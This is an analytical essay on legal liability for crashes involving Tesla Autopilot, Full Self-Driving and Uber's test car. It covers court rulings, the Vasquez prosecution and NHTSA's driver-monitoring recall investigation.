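Banner's widow sued for strict liability and negligence, and in November 2023 Judge Reid Scott of the Palm Beach County circuit court let her seek punitive damages. *Judge finds evidence that Tesla, Musk knew about Autopilot defect* (Jin and Levine, 2023) reports that Scott found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective. Another Tesla driver, Joshua Brown, had died in 2016 when Autopilot failed to detect a crossing lorry. Scott called Brown's and Banner's crashes "eerily similar" and thought it reasonable to conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" of the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He would also have let the jury hear that the warnings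 in the manual and the on-screen agreement were inadequate.

The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal overturned Scott's order in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025). According to the court, Scott had relied on three failings: Tesla knew about the danger from cross traffic but had not fixed it or adequately warned of it, and had misrepresented the technology in its advertising; it let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic; and it monitored drivers through the steering wheel when it could have used a camera.

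The appeal judges applied Florida's manslaughter standard for punitive damages, as Bloom later did in *Benavides*, and noted that even gross negligence in the ordinary sense does not meet it. They used the wording of the criminal jury instruction, so Banner's estate had to show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that Autopilot was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". That is hard to show for a system that completes most trips without incident.

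The judges held that the estate had not made the required showing. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The manual told drivers never to depend on cruise control to slow the car adequately, and said the system could not detect every object, especially above 50 mph. Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message saying it did not make the car autonomous and was for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic. Each time a driver switched on Autosteer, the screen was programmed to show a reminder to keep hands on the wheel.

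All of these were advance instructions. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (2025) reports that the NTSB blamed Banner's failure to react on over-reliance on automation, but also found that in the seconds before the crash Autopilot gave him no visual or audible warning to put his hands back on the wheel. The appeal judges did not discuss the missing warning. It may not have changed their decision, since punitive damages depend on how culpable the company was, but it would have mattered a good deal more in a trial over whether the warnings were adequate.

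They also did not separately address the complaints about road restrictions and cameras. They wrote that Tesla did not have to answer for leaving out technology that it had never advertised and "did not exist". That is a fair reply to the claim that the car should have braked for crossing traffic, but a weaker one to the other two complaints because, by Tesla's own account in *Benavides*, a few cars on sale in 2019 already had such features.

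The judges decided only that the estate could not add a claim for punitive damages. They left open whether the Model 3 was defective and whether Tesla had warned Banner well enough for ordinary liability. Those questions were for a jury, but Tesla settled the case in July 2025 before one heard it. Florida's general reluctance to punish manufacturers also played a part in the ruling. The judges repeated a 1988 observation that the state's Supreme Court had "all but eliminated" punitive awards in product cases, and said this remained largely true. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025) describes a common tactic of repackaging an ordinary defect claim as a punitive one by adding that the manufacturer knew of the danger, and presents recent Florida rulings as a reminder that punitive claims require more than that.

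### Two California juries

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on city streets in Los Angeles in 2019 when her Model S swerved into a kerb. She sued for more than $3 million, saying the airbag had fractured her jaw and knocked out teeth. Roy, Levine and Jin's *California jury finds Tesla Autopilot did not fail in crash case* (2023) reports her claim that she was alert, with her hands on the wheel, and had no time to avoid the kerb. According to CleanTechnica's *California Jury Exonerates Tesla In Autopilot Crash* (2023), she testified that the car prompted her to take over only about a second before the crash. Tesla pointed out that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets.

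The jury found for Tesla on 21 April 2023. Tam and Ozurovich (2023), in *Autonomous vehicles*, explain that the verdict form used the consumer-expectations test, and the jurors decided that Autopilot had met it. They also found that Tesla had neither misstated a fact to Hsu nor intentionally failed to disclose one. Some jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not pilot itself, and that driver distraction caused the crash.

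Under this test, a warning can help defeat a design claim as well as a failure-to-warn claim, because buyers who have read that the car needs an attentive driver will expect less of it. Tam and Ozurovich, who defend manufacturers, think the test also poses a risk to their clients, because jurors may have unrealistic expectations of a new technology. But the test did not require Hsu's jury to consider whether another design, such as one that kept Autopilot off city streets, would have been safer. The trial verdict is also not binding in later cases.

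The second trial came out of a crash on 29 June 2019. Micah Lee was driving his partner, Lindsay Molander, and her eight-year-old son home on a California freeway when his Model 3 turned sharply off the road, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and both passengers suffered severe injuries. In *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief*, Michaels, Baidas and Sauber (2023) argued that Autopilot made the turn and left Lee about 1.3 seconds to correct it. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

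The brief alleged both a design defect and a manufacturing defect, but the jurors had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. On 31 October 2023, they voted 9–3 that none had (Carrier Management, 2023). A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from what the maker intended or from other units of the same model. If the fault lay in software that every Model 3 shared, Lee's car would have matched the others, and asking about a manufacturing defect was the wrong question. The plaintiffs had shown the jury a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a defect, and Tesla later changed the system so that Autopilot could not make such a turn. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of an automated-driving company, said that he would have found the case confusing as a juror.

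The same article presents the verdict as a sign that juries accept Tesla's argument that drivers bear ultimate responsibility. Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, also thought that both California juries were "still really focused" on the human in the driver's seat. That fits what Hsu's jurors said, but the Molander verdict is poor evidence for it, because a juror could have voted for Tesla without deciding how well Lee supervised the car or what Tesla had told him.

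### When the injured person was not driving

Hsu and Banner were both drivers. A driver who sues has to explain why they ignored the warnings, and any fault the jury assigns to them reduces the award or, in most states, can eliminate it. A pedestrian or someone in another car never agreed to anything on a Tesla's screen. If they sue, the argument that the driver should have known better is a reason to make the driver pay as well, and Tesla avoids liability only if the jury finds no defect or decides that the driver's conduct was the sole cause.

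Molander and her son had no control over the car either, but they still lost because even a blameless claimant must prove a defect. Tesla had filed claims for contribution and indemnity against the estate of Lee, the driver, so if the passengers had won, it could have tried to recover some of the damages from the estate.

Bystanders have a harder time bringing claims over advertising because they did not buy the car or rely on anything its maker said. Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim in *Benavides* for that reason. A California judge, Rebekah Evenson, took a different view in a suit over the death of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old killed when a Tesla on Autopilot struck his family's pickup truck in 2019. Tesla argued that it had made no misrepresentations to his family, according to an account on the Oregon Legislature's website. In March 2025, Evenson held that a jury could decide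 whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Musk, according to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber. Under that reasoning, a company that misleads a driver may be liable to the people the driver hits. The case settled after the *Benavides* verdict, so no jury decided the question.

### Statements that undo a warning

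*Mendoza v. Tesla* raised a conflict between the car's manual, which said the driver must watch the road, and the Autopilot name and statements by Tesla's chief executive, which suggested otherwise. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his 2014 Model S, travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a California freeway. His brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured. The family said Mendoza had believed the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored both the manual and active warnings in the car, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

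In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". He ruled at the pleading stage, before any facts had been proved. He gave particular weight to allegations that Tesla employees had worried about the name and that German regulators had asked the company to change it.

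Chhabria also held that Musk's statements could support a claim. Musk had called Autopilot "probably better" than a human driver and autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". He made those remarks two years after the car's model year, but they could still have misled an owner because Tesla can update its cars' software remotely. Predictions do not normally count as fraud, but Chhabria made an exception because buyers might reasonably think the head of a car company had special knowledge of what its cars would soon do.

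The family's difficulty was that their complaint identified only the name "Autopilot" as something Mendoza had relied on. California sometimes lets plaintiffs challenge a long advertising campaign without identifying particular advertisements, but Chhabria was not convinced that Musk's remarks, made over six years about a fast-changing technology, shared one message. To use any remark at trial, the family would have needed evidence that Mendoza relied on it. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* says Musk's promises would have become evidence at trial but does not mention this requirement. The *Benavides* plaintiffs did not have to meet it for their failure-to-warn claim, which depended on what a reasonable person might believe.

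Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed Autopilot's limits, though he let the family amend it. Someone who tells a half-truth may have a duty to add the missing context, but the family argued that the name "Autopilot" was simply a lie.

In December 2025, a federal appeal court read some of Musk's statements more favorably. Investors had sued over Tesla's marketing, and the judges noted that the company had also said its technology needed a "fully attentive driver". They read the statements together to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). Because shareholders brought the claim, the ruling does not settle what a car buyer would understand. But the court used the warning to interpret Musk's claims, whereas Chhabria accepted that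 such claims might have defeated the warning.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case over the same marketing and did not have to link it to any crash. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla argued that its many disclosures about supervision kept the statements from misleading anyone. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that in June 2024 administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

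After a five-day hearing, the judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The ruling said the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

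Tesla also sued to overturn the decision. According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla said that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous, and that the department had called no consumer witnesses. The second point reflects the main difference from the lawsuits, which is that the department could find the advertising misleading without showing that it had misled a particular driver. Its decision would therefore not by itself prove anyone's claim for damages. Hsu's jury had to decide whether Tesla had made a false statement to her, and found that it hadn't.

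### The 2026 settlements

Tesla settled the *Mendoza* case on confidential terms by early September 2026, before a jury could decide whether the name had misled Mendoza. It had also settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a 71-year-old who was killed in 2023 while directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. A Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her in blinding sun glare. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

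Story's case could have produced a ruling on takeover requests, but no court decided whether Tesla owed Story a system that could warn the driver when its cameras were impaired. NHTSA has found other crashes in poor visibility in which Tesla's system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver in time to react. A driver may accept everything in the manual and still depend on the car for that warning.

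The settlements do not prove that Tesla cannot win before a jury, though Electrek treats them as an admission of this. A company may settle to avoid legal costs, publicity or the disclosure of documents even when it expects to win, and the sums are secret. One recent settlement, reached in April 2026 with the family of a passenger who died in a 2018 crash, concerned a speed limiter rather than automation (Electrek, 2026).

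### Katy: the record of who was in control

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Without the car's data, the crash could have looked like another failure of a partially autonomous system at the end of a road.

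The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. A record showing only that the system was on would have been accurate but badly misleading, because it would have omitted the driver's override.

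Pedal data does not answer every question about an override. McGee's Autopilot kept steering while he pressed the accelerator, so a court also needs to know which functions an override suspends and which continue. Pedal position also does not show whether the driver pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious. The Next Web reported in its summary that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash, but the Board had not yet determined a probable cause.

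Molander's lawyers had far less data. Tesla said the fire had made the car's data irretrievable, which left only a recorder covering the last five seconds. The lawyers had to infer Autopilot's use from the steady steering and from the car holding 73 mph with no one pressing the accelerator. In the Katy case, Tesla published its account of the data four days after the crash, and the NTSB's findings later matched it, as Covering Katy reports. By then, prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter.

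## The Uber test car in Tempe: the safety driver convicted, the company not charged

Unlike the driver in the Katy crash, who overrode the system at full throttle, Rafaela Vasquez did too little. She was the safety driver in an Uber test car that hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

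The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which nobody has to watch the road on the routes the system covers. Because the system was still in development, Uber paid people to sit behind the wheel and watch the road throughout, much as a Level 2 driver must.

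### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software or the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her but predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
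| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
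| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The changing labels mattered more because the software discarded her earlier positions each time it relabelled her. It kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane, while she walked steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

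Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a collision called for braking beyond a set limit, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to act. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake up to the limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

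Uber had capped the car's deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. Reaching maximum deceleration therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left before it hit Herzberg. Even without the delay, it could not have reached that maximum in time, though any braking would have softened the impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system prone to false alarms. It was more critical of Uber's decision that the car should not brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

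The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, which avoided her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

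Those are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and they assume ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the maximum speed for Volvo's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber had removed them by December 2018, nine months after the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

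Vasquez therefore got a single alert just before the crash, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. McGee, in *Benavides*, had 1.65 seconds of warning. Vasquez got no hazard warning in the five seconds before her alert, and no inattention reminder at any point in the trip because the camera facing her only recorded. Earlier in the drive, she took control three seconds after an alert that the system was about to disengage, so she could evidently respond to an alert when it gave her time.

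### One person on an 11-mile loop

Uber's procedures required safety drivers to watch the road and the system, hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events. When Vasquez joined in June 2017, two people shared this work, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat with a laptop. That autumn Uber cut the crew to one. It said a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used crews of two, according to Fortune (2019).

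The NTSB thought the change gave the remaining driver more to do. It also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard, or whose presence might have reminded the driver to watch the road.

Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes managers telling staff to "crush miles" and drivers going round the same loops alone for hours. Vasquez had completed her 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers showed him video of himself still typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing, and fired him.

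Uber banned phones and had recordings it could use to enforce the ban, but managers seldom reviewed them, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had never been reprimanded, and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

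One manager told Wired that the company had not wanted its drivers to feel spied on. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to the cars. He urged them to put a second person back in every car.

### What Vasquez was looking at

The recording from the night of the crash is damaging to Vasquez. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. Streaming service records show that her account was playing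 a television programme throughout the drive.

The road had working streetlights, and nothing blocked the safety driver's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That estimate looks cautious, because with the braking force police measured on that road, a car going 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which it would otherwise cover in just over a second.

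Vasquez's account of the phones has changed. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, that her personal phone was in her purse, and that her work phone was on the passenger seat. The tablet had recorded no activity at the time. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later said in *Demand For Dismissal* that her personal phone had been on the passenger seat, playing the talent show *The Voice* through the car's speakers. They said that she was only listening, that Uber allowed this, and that the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a stream of messages from headquarters.

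Vasquez's lawyers said the video supported them, because the work phone had a black case and the personal phone, the only one with the streaming app, had a gold one. Prosecutors answered that she could present this "alternative account" at trial, but no trial took place. The streaming records cannot settle the matter, since they show that a programme was playing but not where Vasquez was looking.

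Vasquez is much less culpable if she was reading messages because her employer required it than if she was watching a talent show against the rules. The danger to Herzberg was the same in either case, since Vasquez looked away from the road for five seconds.

### From negligent homicide to endangerment

Maricopa County's prosecutors, who cover Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, returned the case in March 2019. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She thought the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

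With Uber out of the case, Maricopa County's prosecutors no longer had a conflict of interest. In August 2020 they obtained a grand jury indictment of Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, CKOM reports. County Attorney Allister Adel called distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community", according to Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*.

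Vasquez's lawyers objected to treating the case as ordinary distracted driving. The charge required a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had wrongly let the grand jury compare her with someone driving a normal car rather than someone monitoring an automated one.

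Automation complacency partly supports that argument. But a reasonable person may be more careful than most people are, and under the lawyers' comparison, a trained professional paid to watch the road might even be judged more harshly than an ordinary motorist.

A plea agreement ended the case before a trial jury could consider any of this. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is more blameworthy than negligence, but endangerment is the lesser offence because it does not require a death.

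The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also made Vasquez responsible for the victims' economic losses and left the amount open for a year. The offence was "undesignated", so the court could decide later whether to record it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then it counted as a misdemeanour for most purposes, but as a felony for a few, including gun ownership.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, according to Kratter and Morrison, who suspect the company wanted to avoid handing over documents in a lawsuit. Because of the settlement, no civil jury divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber.

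### The driver's failure and the company's

The NTSB, which does not decide legal liability, came closest to dividing fault. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

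Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. The phone ban was part of a longer booklet of policies, and drivers did not have to sign it. Uber's own rules required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked Vasquez to take one.

Her lawyers read too much into these findings. Kratter and Morrison wrote that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns", because it appears ninth and tenth in a list of 19 findings. But the Board did not rank the findings by importance; the second, for example, is that the emergency services responded promptly.

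Visual Expert, a site that analysed the crash, makes a better criticism. It argues that the Board explained at length how badly people supervise automation, then contradicted itself by agreeing with the police that Vasquez caused the crash. But both findings can be true if the job made inattention likely and she could still have chosen to pay attention.

There is good evidence that the job made inattention likely. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, and Wired recounts a 2013 experiment in which Google had employees test its self-driving cars on their way to work. The employees were told to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google stopped the experiment within weeks.

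Vasquez had been on the road for only 39 minutes, and her 26.5-second look came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, so tiredness from a long shift explains little. Complacency after dozens of uneventful loops is more plausible. But the Board also called that look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so if she was watching it, she had decided to do so before her attention could drift.

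The 18 drivers whom Uber caught using phones are stronger evidence against the company than anything Vasquez did. The checks were infrequent, so there were probably more, and Uber had dismissed nine people for this, so it could hardly call it unforeseeable. Even if the job was possible, Uber should have expected some of its drivers to be looking away at any given time, yet it had removed the second person and switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

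When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a driver monitoring system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. Uber made these changes with hindsight after a death, but putting a second person in each car and regularly checking the recordings would have required no new technology in March 2018.

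### Why the company was harder to charge

*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) explains that a crime usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Prosecutors could argue that a few seconds of video showed both in Vasquez's case.

Different people at Uber made the relevant decisions: engineers set the braking limits, others agreed to switch off Volvo's system, some managers cut the crew, and other managers did not watch the recordings. Each decision had a plausible reason, and each person could assume that some other safeguard would work. Perhaps none of them departed grossly from reasonable care, even if the company as a whole did.

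American prosecutors can charge a company, usually by attributing to it a crime that an employee committed on its behalf. That method works poorly when no single employee's decision was criminal. Here, prosecutors would have had to convict Uber through Vasquez, who by their account was breaking its rules. Miller's email might have helped show that executives knew of the danger, but prosecutors would still have had to prove who read it and what they could reasonably have done in five days. Britain created the offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007 partly to address the problem of relying on one individual's crime. Liability for that offence depends on how senior managers organised the work.

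The driver is much easier to prosecute than the company, because a driver has a licence and a familiar duty to watch the road. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes this position, although Vasquez, unlike some of Elish's operators, could have prevented the death by looking up. Prosecutors also charged the driver after a later crash in Philadelphia involving Ford's BlueCruise.

It is easier to prove that a company broke a specific safety rule than that it was grossly negligent, but few such rules applied to Uber. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so switching off Volvo's system was lawful. Arizona did not require a permit or a safety plan from a company testing with a person in the car. China's trial rules for road tests, as Singh and Singh describe them, require a permit, a qualified safety driver, a data recorder and remote monitoring of the car. Rules like these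 let a regulator act against a badly run test programme before anyone dies, without having to prove what any manager was thinking.

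## US safety agencies on driver monitoring: the Autopilot recall and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

NHTSA already regulates companies that sell partially autonomous cars to the public, and it can act without proving a crime. From August 2021 to April 2024, it investigated how well Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and Tesla recalled about two million cars as a result. The NTSB examined two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system.

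The Ford crashes are a useful comparison because Ford had taken two precautions that the *Benavides* plaintiffs accused Tesla of omitting. BlueCruise used a camera to track the driver's eyes and allowed hands-free driving only on approved highways.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation began with Teslas that hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier crashes. Onboard video showed that drivers could have seen these scenes for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. In 11 of the crashes, the cars detected hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no inattention reminder before the final minute, and four of those never gave one.

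In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), the stage at which it tests cars and compares them with rival models. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, usually because they had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down the remaining 467.

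| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 489 | 16 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. Of the 16 crashes that NHTSA set aside, four lacked enough data to judge, and one involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA counted separately.

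For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. An attentive driver would have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including at least ten seconds in 19, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all.

NHTSA noted that these drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for attention. This is worse for Tesla than evidence of ignored reminders, because it means that often nothing triggered a reminder in the first place. McGee's behavior in the last 20 seconds before the *Benavides* crash, when he had a hand on the wheel and his eyes on the floor, was apparently not unusual.

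Other crashes followed accidental overrides, in which the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising they had taken back the steering. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA's figures cannot show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because the investigation had no comparison group and people also look away from the road in ordinary cars. Tesla's own data would not have answered the question either, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA said it relied on the circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple comparison of rates. Those circumstances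 seem a reasonable basis for finding that Autopilot did not hold drivers' attention, but they give no estimate of how many lives a better design would have saved.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", since other companies preferred words like "assist".

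The comparison weakens Tesla's argument in *Benavides* that its design was typical. However, the comparison drew on an investigation that ran until 2024, so it doesn't establish what was normal when McGee bought his car.

### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air update.

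The update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, used it away from limited-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drive Tesla's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall* (2024) reports that drivers were given more alerts on roads with intersections. When the car alerted the driver therefore depended partly on the road, but Tesla still let people use Autosteer outside the highways it was designed for.

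Tesla also introduced a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A suspension that carries over to later drives closes the loophole McGee used to clear his strikeouts and gives drivers a reason to heed reminders.

To reduce confusion about which Autopilot functions were on, Tesla gave drivers the option to start both cruise control and Autosteer with a single pull of the stalk. Previously, one pull started cruise control and two pulls added Autosteer. According to CBT News, the single-pull option was off by default, and drivers could change the setting while the car was moving.

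### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the recall on the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the opening document of RQ24-009, cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update, and records no injuries in them. NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse, and asked why Tesla had made some related improvements outside the recall.

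Twenty crashes among two million cars show that the update had not eliminated the problem, but they prove little about whether it reduced the risk. NHTSA's own tests gave the agency another reason to doubt the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a May 2024 letter in which the agency said it was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update. Testers had covered the camera inside the car, so the result suggests that drivers who block the camera, or whose cars lack one, may get warnings no sooner than before. It does not show how the updated system performs when the camera is uncovered.

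By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those in the recall, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts the cars that received new software but doesn't measure whether the software makes drivers pay attention, which is the subject of RQ24-009. A completion rate is more informative in a recall of faulty airbags, where replacing the part removes the danger.

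### Full Self-Driving and impaired cameras

NHTSA has also investigated how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, performs when glare, fog or dust impairs its road-facing cameras. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation (PE24-031) to an engineering analysis (EA26-002). The crashes that prompted the investigation included the fatal pedestrian crash that led to the *Story* settlement.

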